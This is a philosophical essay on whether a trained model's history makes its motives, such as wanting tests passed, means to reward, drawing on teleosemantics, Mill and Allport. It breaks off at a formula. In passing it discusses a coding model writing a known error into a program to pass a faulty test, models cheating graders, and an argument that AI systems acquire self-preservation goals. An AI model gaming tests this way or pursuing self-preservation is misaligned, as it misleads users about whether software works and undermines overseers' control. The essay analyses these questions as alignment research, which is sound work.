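# Training history and the structure of motives: does selection define what is wanted for its own sake, or only give evidence of it?

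## What does it mean to want something for itself or as a means?

Philosophers of mind and action distinguish between wanting something for its own sake and wanting it as a means to something else. A commuter usually wants the bus ride only because it gets her to the office, but she may want her children to do well even if nothing further comes of it. If the office moves next door, she will no longer want the bus ride but will still want her children to do well. The distinction therefore helps predict what people will do when their circumstances change.

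Many dispositions also have a selection history: evolution, reinforcement or training made them common or strong because of their effects. One might infer from this history what is wanted and why. Evolution favoured thirst because animals that drank lived to reproduce, so perhaps an animal wants water as a means to reproducing. Developers train AI models by rewarding success at tasks, so perhaps a trained model wants success as a means to reward. Someone who reasons like this might mean that the history makes the motive a means by definition, or only that the history is evidence, possibly weak, about how the motive works now. These two claims are easy to confuse, and the difference matters a good deal for AI systems because developers know how they trained a model far better than they know what motivates it.

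### Final, instrumental, mixed and realizer motives

To have a final motive is to want something at least partly for its own sake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) calls this an intrinsic desire, and other philosophers call it "ultimate". The object need not be noble, or even sensible. Bernard Williams imagined a madman who wants a chimpanzees' tea party to be held in a cathedral. May (2011) points out in *Psychological Egoism* that the man might arrange for the party in his will, in which case he could hardly want it for the pleasure of watching, since he would be dead when it happened.

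A motive is instrumental if the agent wants something only because they think it will lead to something else they want. The word "only" excludes mixed wants, which are common. In the encyclopedia's example, a father wants his child to do well both for the child's own sake and because he would lose sleep if the child were doing badly. If he would no longer lose sleep, his motive might weaken a little, but it would not vanish.

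A realizer desire, as the encyclopedia uses the term, is a desire for something that counts as an instance of what you want. It is easy to mistake for an instrumental desire. Suppose a drunk is shouting under your window and you want to stop yourself from shouting back. You may want this because you think shouting back would get rocks thrown at the window. Holding your tongue is then a means to an unbroken window, and it can fail, since the drunk may throw rocks anyway. But you may also want to be a civil person. Holding your tongue is itself an instance of civility, whatever the drunk does next, so in this case your desire to hold back is a realizer desire.

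An agent's means-end structure is the pattern of dependence, at a given time, among its motives and its beliefs about what leads to what. One act can fit several structures. May retells a story in which Abraham Lincoln, while arguing that everyone is ultimately self-interested, stopped to save some piglets from drowning. When challenged, he said he had done it for his own peace of mind. He may have been right about his motive, but someone who wanted the piglets safe for their own sake would also have saved them and felt the same relief afterwards.

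Some dispositions have no means-end structure. For weeks after moving house, a man keeps reaching for the light switch where it was in his old home. He does not want to touch that patch of wall, for itself or for anything else. The encyclopedia gives the example of stuttering. If desiring something were just being disposed to act so as to bring it about, a woman who tends to stutter would desire to stutter. The usual fix is to add belief, so that desiring something means being disposed to take whatever actions one believes likely to bring it about. This roughly separates desires from habits, since a person who wants light will try the other wall, a torch or the curtains, whereas the habit produces one movement in response to one cue. But a person can fit the revised definition without having the desire. The philosopher Dennis Stampe described a tennis player who believes that serving in a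 certain way will make her double fault, and whose nerves then make her serve that way, though she does not want to double fault.

A bare habit, like a final motive, serves no further end. Showing that a disposition serves no further end is therefore not enough to show that its bearer wants anything for its own sake.

The word "motive" can otherwise stay broad. Heathwood (2019), in *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, distinguishes being genuinely attracted to something from wanting it in a merely behavioural sense, which is being disposed to try to get it. Questions about means and ends arise even for the behavioural sense, so we can ask them about an AI system without first deciding whether it is conscious.

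### A model that writes programs

Take a language model that writes programs, trained with a reward for passing tests. The tests are unit tests, short checks that run a program on chosen inputs and compare its output with the expected output. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, describe reinforcement from such tests as a standard recipe. In its conventional form, the reward for a program *y* written for a problem *x* is

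R(x, y) = 1 if *y* passes every test for *x*, and 0 otherwise.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the stages in which developers make such a model. In pre-training, a neural network learns to predict vast amounts of text, and the training algorithm adjusts the strengths of the network's internal connections, called weights, when its predictions are wrong. This produces a base model with broad knowledge. In post-training, developers refine the base model, partly by reinforcement, in which the model writes programs, an automated grader scores them, and the algorithm changes the weights to make programs like the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers then put the model to use with its weights fixed, apart from occasional updates. Exceptions are still at the research stage. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026) reports one. Downes (2026), in a commentary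 of the same title, describes how the researchers gave a model a broken version of itself to repair.

The scoring step compares programs written for the same problem. In one common method, which Li and colleagues used, the model writes 16 programs per problem. If 4 of them pass, the average reward is 0.25, and the algorithm converts each program's reward into a rescaled distance from that average, which is about +1.7 for a program that passed and −0.6 for one that failed. These numbers set the direction and size of the push on the weights. If all 16 fail, there is no push.

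So the reward changes the model's weights after the model has written its program. The model's input is the problem, and the reward need not appear in it. *Reward is not the optimization target*, an essay on reinforcement learning, describes reward as something that "chisels cognitive grooves into an agent". A model may still have beliefs about reward, since it has read text about how developers train models, but being trained does not by itself give it those beliefs.

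Passing the tests is also different from writing working software, because a program can pass and still be wrong on inputs that the tests do not cover. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) aims to fix this problem by rewarding formal proof instead. For the developer, passing tests is a means, or at best a sign that the software works. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy observe in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that reward functions often mix what people want as an end (a "terminal goal" in machine learning) with what they want as a means. The model has its own structure of means and ends, and nothing in the training procedure copies the developer's structure into it.

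Suppose the training works and the model now reliably writes programs that pass. It might want the tests passed for their own sake. It might want them passed as a means to reward. It might want working software, in which case it cares about test results because they are evidence that the program works. Or it might be running on habit, producing the sort of code that training made usual for that sort of problem. (There are other possibilities. If the model wants to do what the user asks, and the user has asked for the tests to pass, then passing them is an instance of what it wants, and the motive is a realizer.)

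Wanting to pass a test for its own sake and wanting to pass it as a means lead to different actions when the test is faulty. For example, a test for a calendar program might wrongly expect 1900 to count as a leap year.

| What moves the model | What it does with the faulty test | What the motive to pass depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Tests passed, for their own sake | Writes the error into the program | No further end |
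| Tests passed, as a means to reward | Writes in the error if it believes the grader uses this test | Wanting reward, and believing that passing brings it |
| Working software | Writes the correct rule and fails the test | Wanting working software, and taking a pass as a sign of it |
| Habit | Whatever is usual for problems that look like this | Nothing wanted; only the cue |

If every test in training was sound and thorough, all four could have produced the same programs. *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a post on predicting what AI systems will do, argues that motives matter in practice because very similar behaviour in training can lead to radically different outcomes in use, depending on what motivated it.

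The line between a motive and a habit may be less clear in a network than in the table. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, the longer post that it clarifies, uses "motivation" for any pattern in a model that favours actions the model believes will lead to some result. It contrasts this with a robot that has a rule of the form "if trash is in the centre of view, run this grabbing routine". But it also allows very narrow motivations, such as one for a closing bracket after every opening bracket, and treats the difference between goal-directed and rote behaviour as a matter of degree. That seems right, and a real model could well have a mixture of the two. We can still ask how much of a given behaviour would survive a change in what the model believes about reward.

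### Two questions in "why does it do that?"

"Because passing got rewarded" correctly explains how the model acquired its disposition to write programs that pass. It sounds much like "because it wants reward", but that is a claim about what the disposition depends on now, and it may be false.

Biologists have a standard distinction, drawn by the evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr in 1961, between proximate causes, the immediate influences on a trait, and ultimate causes, which explain historically why an organism has that trait rather than another. *Cause and Effect in Biology Revisited* (Laland, Sterelny and colleagues, 2011) discusses his example of bird migration in detail. The proximate causes include how a bird times its journey and finds its way, such as the effect of day length on a hormone in its brain. The ultimate cause is the selective advantage of migrating. A full account needs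 both, and Mayr thought that many heated disputes in biology came from treating them as rivals. For the coding model, the ultimate cause of its passing programs is a long record of rewards, and the proximate cause is whatever now happens in the network when it reads a problem.

An ultimate cause is different from an ultimate desire. In May's example, we might want water solely because wanting it helped our ancestors to survive and spread their genes, but the desire is still for water. A thirsty person need not be thinking about genes, and would want water just as much if they could no longer reproduce. The philosopher Simon Blackburn calls the mistake of inferring a person's "true" psychology from the success of their genes the "biologist's fallacy". Haig (2013), in *Proximate and ultimate causes*, argues that even within biology "ultimate cause" conflates a trait's history with its adaptive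 function, and recommends giving up the term. "Selection history" and "final motive" are safer terms because readers are unlikely to confuse them.

Laland and colleagues raise a different objection, that Mayr's scheme makes it look as if selective history shapes mechanisms but not the reverse. Peahens' preferences shape peacocks' tails, and the tails in turn shape the preferences, so a mechanism at work in one generation becomes part of the selective history of the next. Similarly, in training, the model writes the programs that the grader scores, so its present dispositions limit what training can reinforce. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* suggests that many current models finish training without certain ways of cheating the grader because they never tried them. Although history and mechanism shape each other over time, the questions about them should stay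 separate, because how a disposition arose and what it now depends on can have different answers at any given moment.

### Three claims about history and motive

Let M be a motive, such as wanting to get the tests passed, and let E be an end, such as reward. We can then state three claims about them exactly.

(a) Historical definition: M is instrumental to E if and only if selection favoured M because M led to E.

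(b) On the present-structure view, M is instrumental to E at time *t* if and only if M's hold on the agent at *t* depends on the agent wanting E and believing that M's object leads to E.

(c) Evidence claim: learning that selection favoured M because M led to E changes the probability that M now depends on E.

M's "hold" is its power to move the agent. The motive is strictly instrumental if all of that power depends on E, and mixed if only part of it does. Realizer motives fall outside (b) because the agent sees their object as an instance of E, not as something that leads to E. Philosophers disagree about which present facts this dependence consists in, but for the coding model it means roughly that the motive to pass tests would lose its force if the model stopped wanting reward or came to believe that passing tests brought none. Because (b) specifies a time and (a) does not, a motive can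 stop being instrumental on the present-structure view without any change in its past.

The historical definition and the present-structure view conflict. If both were true, a motive would depend on an end now exactly when selection favoured it for leading to that end. Thirst is a counterexample, because selection favoured it for leading to reproduction, but its hold does not depend on wanting to reproduce. A motive can also depend on an end without having been selected for leading to it. Suppose a user tells the finished model that the software will not build without a file called "settings". The model now wants to create that file purely as a means to a working build, though no selection process ever favoured a motive to create it. The model worked out that the file was needed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that instrumental desires ordinarily arise this way, by reasoning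 from something already wanted to what would make it more likely.

A defender of (a) could reply that training favoured a general disposition to find and use means, and it very likely did. But training favoured that disposition because it led to reward, so the definition makes the motive instrumental to reward, when the model's aim is a working build.

One could also try to reconcile (a) and (b) by saying that "instrumental" has two senses. A trait can have a selected function, the effect that explains why selection favoured it, and some philosophers, including Ruth Millikan and David Papineau, explain what desires are in terms of biological function. If (a) only describes what a motive has the function of bringing about, it need not contradict (b). But then (a) no longer settles whether the model will keep passing tests once it believes that nobody is scoring them, which is usually what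 people want to know when they ask whether it is seeking reward.

The evidence claim is compatible with the present-structure view, just as a doctor can define measles by the virus and still treat a rash as evidence of it. The present-structure view defines what makes a motive instrumental, and the evidence claim concerns how likely a motive is to be instrumental, given a certain past. Someone might think there is a 20% chance that the model's motive depends on reward, then raise that to 40% after learning how its developers trained it. Both claims can be true in this case, and the motive could still easily be final. It is also possible for (b) to be true and (c) false. If a model that wanted the tests passed for their own sake would have earned the same rewards, and was just as likely to come out of that training, then the record of rewards should not change anyone's estimate.

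## Can the reason a disposition was selected define what it is for?

A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but only the pumping is what it is for. The difference seems to lie in the past, since animals have hearts because their ancestors' hearts pumped blood, and the noise didn't help hearts persist. Several philosophers have built theories of function on this idea, and some have extended it from organs to desires. If history can define what a heart is for, perhaps it can also define what a motive is for, and the historical definition of an instrumental motive would then be supported by a serious theory.

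### From hearts to desires

Larry Wright's 1973 article set the terms of the modern debate, and Godfrey-Smith (1993), in *Functions*, credits it with changing the debate's direction. Wright held that the function of X is Z when X does Z and X is there because it does Z. The heart's function is to pump blood, since hearts pump blood and are there because they do. Hearts also make a noise, but this is not their function because it is not why they are there.

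But how can what a heart does today explain why it is there today? Millikan (1989), in *In Defense of Proper Functions*, complains that Wright leaves this unexplained, and her own definition puts the cause firmly in the past. Roughly, an item has F as a "proper function" if it meets one of two conditions:

1. It is a copy, or a copy of a copy, of earlier items that did F partly because of the features it copies, and it exists because they did F.
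2. It is the product of a device that has F as a proper function and that normally gets F done by producing items like this one.

Hearts meet the first condition. The second allows new things to have functions, which Millikan calls derived functions. For example, a chameleon's skin has the function of hiding the animal, which it does by producing colour patterns. A pattern that no chameleon has worn before therefore has the function of hiding the chameleon that wears it.

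Defining a thing's function by its history lets us say when it malfunctions. A diseased heart may be unable to pump, but pumping is still its function, which is why we call it diseased. If a thing's function were whatever it can now do, the diseased heart would have lost its function rather than failed at it. Resembling a working example is also neither sufficient nor necessary for having the same function. Driftwood may look very like an oar without being one, and a can opener built on an entirely new principle is still a can opener even if it doesn't work.

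History also distinguishes the effect a thing is for from its other effects. In the water cycle, clouds produce rain, which fills the rivers, but clouds are not for filling rivers. Millikan says that they function *as* rain producers, much as a rock can function as a paperweight, but have no function in the sense that implies a purpose.

A desire for chocolate leads people to eat chocolate, but also to walk to the shop, spend money and put on weight, so a theory of desire has to explain why the desire is for the chocolate and not for the walk. Papineau (1993), in *The Teleological Theory of Representation*, answers that a desire is for the effect it has the biological purpose of producing, which is the effect that led selection to favour the ability to form desires of that type. This selection can happen within one lifetime, when an animal learns from the results of its actions. Theories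 of this kind also explain why Stampe's nervous tennis player does not count as wanting to double fault. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the reason is that her belief about the serve does not have the function of causing double faults.

Fred Dretske, in *Explaining Behavior* (1988), gave learning the central role. Ludwig (1993), in *Dretske on Explaining Behavior*, illustrates the theory with a thermostat. A drop in temperature triggers the thermostat to turn on the heater, rather than the washing machine, because somebody once connected it that way. Dretske calls the act of connecting it a structuring cause, and he thinks that we cite structuring causes when we explain what people do by giving their reasons. Suppose that a certain state of a rat's brain occurs only when a light is on, and that pressing a bar while the light is on produces food. Through learning, the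 state comes to cause bar-pressing because it indicates the light, and indicating the light becomes its function. Dretske counts such a state as a belief. He identifies a basic desire for food with the tendency for these links to form when a movement results in food, an idea that Timothy Schroeder later developed into a theory of desire based on learning.

### Training as a source of functions

These theories apply quite easily to AI, because training changes a network according to its outputs. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) treats training as a form of artificial selection that gives functions to a model's weights. The comparison is close for reinforcement learning on code, because the algorithm selects among varied programs the model has written.

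Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, starts from the philosopher Nicholas Shea's account, in which three kinds of process can stabilise a disposition. For example, natural selection can spread a disposition to find food through a population, finding food can keep an individual alive and so preserve its dispositions, and learning can reinforce the disposition when the food arrives. An outcome counts as a success if outcomes of that kind helped to stabilise the disposition. A frog snaps its tongue at little black flying things, but this behaviour stabilised because those things tended to be nutritious flies, so a frog that catches a flying speck of dirt has failed.

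Williams argues that training likewise fixes what counts as success for a language model. Pre-training stabilises a disposition to produce likely text, whether or not it is true. Many developers then use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare answers, a second network learns to predict their preferences, and training pushes the model towards answers that this network scores highly. If people prefer accurate answers, accuracy is part of what stabilised the model's dispositions. Suppose that Poland moves its capital to Kraków and hardly anyone hears about it, so both kinds of model still give Warsaw as the capital. The model with only pre-training has succeeded, because "Warsaw" is still what people usually write, but the model trained with human feedback has made a mistake.

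This is a sensible way to assign tasks, although the history may not be as clear as the example suggests. People can only prefer answers that look accurate to them, so one could also say that human feedback selects for convincing answers. The coding model's history is clearer because its grader responded only to test results. By the reasoning Williams applies to the frog, passing the tests therefore counts as success, even if the program is broken.

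*The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) addresses the related question of whether a model's words can refer to anything. It separates a model's proximate function, such as predicting the next word, from ultimate functions the model might acquire, such as describing the world accurately. It considers human feedback as one possible source of functions that involve the world. An ultimate function, like an ultimate cause, need not be a final motive.

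Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, addresses means and ends more directly. He argues that reinforcement learning produces agents and that supervised learning, in which a system learns from examples labelled with the right answers, does not. Both produce systems that respond selectively to their inputs, which is enough for agency by Dretske's criteria. But only reinforcement learning is sensitive to the instrumental value of an output, so only it produces systems that exploit how their outputs affect what they encounter next. For example, a coding model might add a line that prints the value of a variable, use that value to find a bug, and then pass the tests. The reward for passing can strengthen the tendency to add such lines, even though it arrives several steps later.

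Printing the variable then has the function of leading to something else, which makes it sound like a means. But the model might print the variable because it expects the value to be useful, or only because printing has become routine at that stage of the work. In both cases, training selected printing because it was useful.

*An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals* (Fourie, 2025) applies Aristotle's account of purposes to AI. Aristotle thought that an oak grows and reproduces by its own nature, whereas a bed is for sleeping on only because people make it and use it for that. Fourie treats advanced AI systems as complicated artefacts, whose ends come from design, training and deployment. Once someone has imposed an end, certain conditions become necessary for reaching it, which Aristotle called hypothetical necessity. A system that has to pursue a task for months, for instance, will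 need to keep running and have access to computers. Fourie uses this to explain why AI systems would tend to develop instrumental goals such as self-preservation and acquiring resources. This may well explain why such goals are useful, but a bed has an imposed end and wants nothing, so an imposed end cannot by itself show that a system wants that end, or wants anything else as a means to it. Fourie's argument does not require the system to want anything, since the Aristotelian framework describes purposes without assuming human-like agency.

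### Function, content and means-end structure

History might fix a motive's function, its content (what it is a motive for, and so what would satisfy it) or its place in a means-end structure. Papineau derives content from function. The arguments for looking to history are much weaker for structure, so history might fix a motive's function and content without fixing its place in that structure.

Suppose training favoured the motive to pass tests because passing led to reward, but the motive now moves the model whether or not the model wants reward. Perhaps the motive is malfunctioning, like a diseased heart that is supposed to pump and cannot. Even so, a motive that is supposed to depend on wanting reward may not in fact depend on it. Whether a motive is instrumental depends on how it works now, much as whether a rock functions as a paperweight depends on whether it is holding down paper.

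History may be needed to determine which of a desire's many effects is its content, because every desire has unintended consequences. But when an agent wants something as a means, its own belief about what leads to what already picks out the end. If the model wants to pass because it thinks passing brings reward, then reward is the end, and history isn't needed to single it out.

A defender of the historical definition could reply that beliefs and desires have their contents only because of their history, so any structure made of them is also historical. If Papineau is right about content, that is true in a way. But two agents can have motives with the same contents arranged differently. For example, two people may both want to paint and want money, while only one of them paints for the money.

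Papineau also has an example in which history seems to reveal structure directly. A woman keeps wanting to go to a certain spot in a park and is not sure why. It could be the flowers or the restful atmosphere. Everyday psychology may not be able to settle it, but some past effect of the desire explains why it has persisted, and on Papineau's theory that effect is what she wants. If the effect was seeing the flowers, her history seems to show that she goes to the spot as a means to seeing them. Now suppose the gardeners move the flower bed to the other side of the park and tell her so. She might lose interest in the old spot and start going to the new one, or she might contentedly keep visiting a bare patch of ground for years. Her history up to the move is the same in both cases, but going to the spot looks like a means to seeing flowers only if she follows them. Papineau could insist that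 the woman at the bare patch still wants flowers and keeps failing to get them. Even if he is right about the content of her desire, that gives us no reason to expect her to go to the new flower bed.

Elsewhere in the chapter, Papineau draws the distinction himself. Suppose that doing X regularly leads to some result G. An animal that wants G may do X because it believes that X leads to G. Alternatively, reinforcement may give the animal a desire for X "in itself". Papineau calls this a derived desire because it grew out of the desire for G, but an animal that wants X for its own sake has a final motive. He reports that although he has often bought chocolate at the corner shop, he has no desire to visit the shop as an end in itself. He could have acquired that desire, and the shop would still have been useful to him because it sold chocolate.

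Millikan's derived functions probably offer the best defence of the historical definition. In the earlier example, a coding model wants to create a "settings" file because the software will not build without one. Training never favoured that particular motive, but it may have favoured a planning mechanism whose function is to achieve whatever the model currently aims at, by producing motives to take the necessary steps. The motive to create the file would then have the derived function of getting the software to build, which is the right answer. But the historical definition gets this answer only by relying on the model's present structure, in this case what the model is aiming at and what it believes is necessary. If the model had only wanted to please the user, and had thought that creating the file would do that, the same training would have given the motive the derived function of pleasing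 the user.

Of these philosophers, Dretske comes closest to claiming that history fixes structure. On his theory, a rat presses a bar out of a desire for food because pressing led to food while the rat was learning. Ludwig objects that learning cannot recruit a belief to one kind of behaviour, because no belief produces only one kind. Someone who believes that a colleague has insulted him may do nothing, return the insult or plot the colleague's downfall, depending on what else he wants and believes at the time. Dretske's theory also requires the rat to have a present desire for food, in the form of a tendency to build links when food arrives. In a language model, the corresponding tendency to build links when reward arrives belongs to the training algorithm, which developers normally stop running before release. It is therefore hard to conclude from Dretske's theory that a finished model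 wants reward, however much reward shaped it.

Wright had a formula for behaviour that sounds like a definition of a means. An agent does B for the sake of G if B tends to bring about G and B occurs because it tends to bring about G. But as Millikan reads him, he explains this "because" by the agent's present dispositions, not its past. Millikan herself thinks that even conscious intentions may depend on history, and that philosophers have resisted this only because they assume that people's intentions are given to them in consciousness. But her claim is about what makes a state an intention to do a certain thing, not about whether someone has that intention because of another intention.

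Williams makes the corresponding point about what a model represents. A model whose task is to produce likely text might arrive at "Warsaw" using an internal structure that matches the real relations between countries and capitals, or one that reflects only which words tend to occur together. We can't determine from the task alone which structure the model uses. Williams proposes adjusting the model's internal states to match each structure more closely and seeing which adjustment improves its performance more.

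### Would every evolved desire be a means to reproduction?

Thirst is one example of a general problem for the historical definition. If a motive is instrumental to whatever effect led selection to favour it, then every evolved desire is instrumental to reproduction, even in people who have decided not to have children.

Papineau describes how evolution could have produced "super-rational" beings whose only aim was to pass on their genes, and who would eat, keep warm or have sex only when the evidence indicated that this would help. Instead it gave us desires for food, warmth and sex, probably because working out how every action affected reproduction would have been too much for our ancestors' brains. We can tell that we aren't super-rational in this sense because people keep eating chocolate after learning that it only makes them fat and doesn't help them reproduce. Eating helps both kinds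 of being to reproduce, so selection would have favoured it in both. The historical definition therefore classes eating as a means to reproduction in both, and fails to distinguish the two kinds of eating.

Selection can even work against what an agent wants. Papineau's character Cuthbert Coward would far rather stay unhurt than win a battle. If natural selection has given him a tendency to believe that he will not be hurt, he may join the fight and get a chance at spoils that would help him reproduce. But he fights only because he thinks it is safe, and would run away if he knew better. The false belief serves reproduction by frustrating his strongest desire, and it would be very odd to say that he fights in order to reproduce.

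A defender might try to shorten the chain from thirst to reproduction, so that thirst is for water and the later benefits do not count. Papineau fixes the content of a desire in a similar way, by asking what result it is supposed to produce when it combines with beliefs in the choice of an action. This works well for content, but if the chain stops at water, thirst has no further end in its history to be a means to, and the same rule would prevent any motive from being instrumental. We could stop somewhere in between, at hydration or survival, but it is hard to think of a good reason to stop there except that the agent actually wants that thing.

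The claim that selection defines what a disposition is for is more plausible if it covers only learning during the agent's own life, and not evolution. If a woman learned to take a short cut because it got her home early, taking it probably is a means to getting home early. But she presumably wanted to get home early, and that may be why the example is convincing. We cannot likewise assume that a trained model wants reward, because whether it does is what we were trying to find out.

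We could also accept the conclusion as a claim about biological purpose only, but then we could no longer use the definition to work out what would change an agent's behaviour.

### Duplicates and copied weights

The philosopher Donald Davidson described Swampman, an exact physical duplicate of a person formed by chance from molecules drifting in a swamp. Swampman has no ancestors and has learned nothing, so on Millikan's definition his heart does not have the function of pumping blood and his actions have no purposes. Many philosophers find this absurd. Ludwig raises a similar case against Dretske. He points out that if we became convinced that someone had existed for only five minutes, we would still be comfortable explaining what he did by his reasons.

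Millikan accepts that the heart of an accidental double has no purpose, although it shows the marks of one, as fool's gold looks like gold. She offers her definition as a theory of what purposes are, comparable to the theory that water is H₂O, so she does not expect it to match everything people are inclined to say about imaginary cases. She adds that in the actual world nothing so complicated turns up without the right sort of history.

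In *The Status of Teleosemantics, or How to Stop Worrying About Swampman*, Papineau says he used to give much the same answer, until a graduate student, Eilert Sundt-Ohlsen, asked him whether it would be all right to kill and eat swamp people. It clearly would not be. Papineau now argues that his theory only identifies the states that play the roles of belief and desire in the actual world. Merely possible swamp people are therefore no threat to it, just as chemists need not worry about a possible planet where some other liquid plays the role of water. He admits that if there were plenty of actual swamp people, they would be a serious problem for the theory.

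This is a good defence of the theory of content, but not of the historical definition. Suppose Swampman is about to open a window because, as we would ordinarily put it, he wants fresh air. If someone tells him the air outside is full of smoke, he leaves the window shut. Whatever plays the role of wanting the window open depends on whatever plays the role of wanting fresh air, just as in the original person. Papineau allows that swamp people would have states that fill these roles, even if "desire" were the wrong word for them. The present-structure view requires only that one of these states dep
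ends on the other.

Unlike swamp people, duplicate AI models exist, since developers routinely copy files of weights. On Millikan's definition, a copy shares the history of its original. Her first condition covers copies of copies, and copied weights exist because of what earlier weights did, so they are a very clear case of inherited function. Weights that an engineer has edited by hand would have a history too. Papineau notes that an artificial brain implant has "a selectional history of a sort", which comes from the beliefs and desires of the technician who made it.

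Copying raises a different problem for the historical definition. Suppose a company archives one copy of a coding model and releases another. Customers like the released copy's tidy code, so the company makes ten thousand more copies of it. These new copies exist because earlier copies pleased customers by writing tidy code, so pleasing customers is plausibly now a function of their motive to write it. The archived copy has no such history. On the historical definition, the motive would be a means to pleasing customers in the new copies but not in the archived one, even though the files are identical and both would react in the same way to news that customers had started to prefer messy code. Identical things can have different functions, as when one of two identical stones is a doorstop and the other is a museum exhibit. But if one copy wrote tidy code only as a means to pleasing customers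 and the other did not, we would expect them to react differently to that news.

Papineau concedes that classifying a desire by its history does not identify anything about its physical make-up that causes behaviour now. He still thinks the history can help us predict what someone will do, because we usually know only some of the present causes. He imagines a machine designed as a bicycle but now used as a spinning wheel. Its origin would add nothing if we knew everything about how the machine works, but if we know only that it is of some use for spinning cotton, learning that it began as a bicycle may explain why it spins so awkwardly.

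## What happens when a motive outlives the reason it was acquired?

A man may begin saving because money buys things, and still be saving forty years later when he buys almost nothing. His past explains how he came to want money, but he may no longer want it for what it buys. Such cases are a good test of the historical definition because the motive seems to change while its origin stays the same.

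### The miser, the sailor and the mother

In *Utilitarianism* (1863), John Stuart Mill held that happiness is the only thing desirable as an end. His opponents objected that people also want other things, such as virtue. Mill agreed, and added that people often want virtue and money for their own sake. We at first want money only for what it will buy, but having money goes together so regularly with getting what we want that we may come to want the money itself. Mill's evidence is that the desire to possess money is often stronger than the desire to use it, and can keep growing while the desires that money once served are fading. He thought that virtue had a similar history. People at first want to be virtuous only because it brings pleasure or protects them from pain, but some come to love virtue for itself.

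On the historical definition, the miser will always want money as a means to what it buys, because that is how his desire for it became strong. On the present-structure view, he once wanted it as a means but no longer does. Suppose he has no heirs and learns that he has a month to live. He would see little point in adding to his pile if he wanted money only for what it buys, so if he keeps adding to it, his motive does not depend on any plan to spend.

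Mill also held that whatever we want for itself we want as "part of happiness", because we find it pleasant to have or painful to lack. In the "Hedonism" chapter of *Principia Ethica*, G. E. Moore thought that Mill had flatly contradicted himself by admitting that people desire money for itself while arguing that they desire only pleasure. Perhaps we can rescue Mill by treating the miser's motive as a realizer, so that having money is an instance of the happiness he wants. Even then, the miser no longer wants money as a means to buying things.

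Mill also noticed that people can keep doing something out of habit after they have stopped wanting it, sometimes against their own considered preference. So the miser's indifference to spending does not prove that he wants money for itself, because he may be unable to stop saving.

The psychologist Gordon Allport (1937), in *The Functional Autonomy of Motives*, turned observations like these into a general theory. Sigmund Freud and William McDougall had traced adult motives to a few instincts, which they thought still drove those motives. Allport replied that adult motives grow out of earlier ones and then become independent of them, so any remaining bond is "historical, not functional". He compared an adult motive to a tree that grew from a seed but is no longer fed by it.

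One of his examples is a man who first went to sea to earn a living. He is now a wealthy banker, and he longs for the sea more than ever. On the historical definition, he still wants the sea as a means to earning a living, if that is why he acquired the longing. This seems wrong, since he neither needs more money nor expects the sea to bring him any. But he may not want the sea for its own sake either. A motive that loses its original end can acquire a new one, and perhaps he now misses the sea because it is the one place where he feels young.

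Allport's example of a reluctant mother is more persuasive. At first she looks after her child only because she fears the law and her neighbours' opinion, or hopes for support in old age. Caring for the child gradually makes her love it. The child grows up to be a criminal who drains her savings, and the neighbours now criticise her for indulging him, but she stands by him. If her devotion grew because it kept the neighbours quiet, the historical definition still counts it as a means of keeping them quiet, even though she can see that it now has the opposite effect.

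Allport's experimental evidence is harder to interpret. Rats that learned a habit while hungry often still performed it when full. Rats that had learned a long route to food kept using it for a time even after learning a shorter one. In another experiment, a researcher put an irritating substance on rats' ears. A month after the experiment began, the rats were still making many cleaning movements, although a microscope showed no trace of irritation. These results show that behaviour can outlast its original cause, but not that the rats wanted to clean their ears or take the long route for its own sake, since both could be habits.

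McDougall objected that if a means could turn into a motive through use, we would feel an ever stronger urge to get dressed. Allport answered that only skills still being learned can become motives. A child learning to dress may do it for its own sake, but an adult who has mastered it does it only for other reasons. Art, science and love, in his view, can motivate people for life because they are never finished. This answer fits poorly with his own rats, which had presumably mastered the long route. But Allport could be wrong about which means become ends and still be right that some do.

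He concluded that psychologists should study motives "in their present structure", and blamed many of psychoanalysis's failures on its preoccupation with early childhood. This is advice about research, not a definition, but it comes close to the present-structure view.

### Choosing an end because it helps to have one

Allport's examples mostly involve motives that become independent of their origins without anyone intending it. People can also adopt an end deliberately because having one would be useful. Schmidtz (2008), in *Choosing Ends*, describes Kate, a teenager who has no idea what to do with her life but badly wants to settle on a career. She decides to become a surgeon, goes to medical school, and comes to pursue surgery for its own sake. Schmidtz calls her earlier goal of settling on a career a *maieutic* end, after the Greek word for midwifery, because one achieves it by acquiring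 other goals.

Schmidtz argues that Kate's reasons for choosing an end can differ from her reasons for pursuing it, so surgery need not be a means to having a career just because she took it up in order to have one. If she had become a surgeon only for the prestige and then stopped caring about prestige, she would have no reason to continue. But she achieved the goal of settling on a career when she settled on surgery, and surgery still has a point even though she is no longer pursuing that goal.

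Schmidtz accepts that some people pursue their careers only for money or to keep busy. He thinks it is an empirical question whether people keep pursuing ends for the reasons they chose them. He suggests that he may have cultivated his love of writing partly because it would help him get a university job, and asks whether that rules out still wanting to write after he retires.

Kate's deliberate choice gave her a motive because of an effect the motive would have, though it is not selection in the way that evolution is. If that choice counts as part of her selection history, then under the historical definition her motive to operate is a means to settling on a career, which she did long ago. On the present-structure view, the motive is final, or mixed if she would care less about surgery without the salary.

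Some motives are useful *because* they are final. Schmidtz observes that we become happy by pursuing things we care about independently of happiness, since otherwise achieving them would give us nothing to be happy about. Mill similarly thought that virtue best promotes the general happiness in people who love it for itself. A process that favours motives that make people happy will therefore tend to favour final ones. The historical definition would then classify those motives as means to happiness, although they produce happiness only because people do not treat them as means.

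### How a cue acquires value

Mill thought that association turns a means into an end, but he did not explain in detail how. Temporal-difference learning, a method from AI research that neuroscientists also use to model the brain, offers a more exact mechanism. *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences* (Sutton, 1988) describes procedures that learn from the difference between successive predictions, whereas conventional methods compare each prediction with the actual outcome.

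The learner stores a value V(*s*) for each situation *s*, which estimates how much reward will follow. When it moves from *s* to the next situation *s′* and receives reward *r*, it makes this change:

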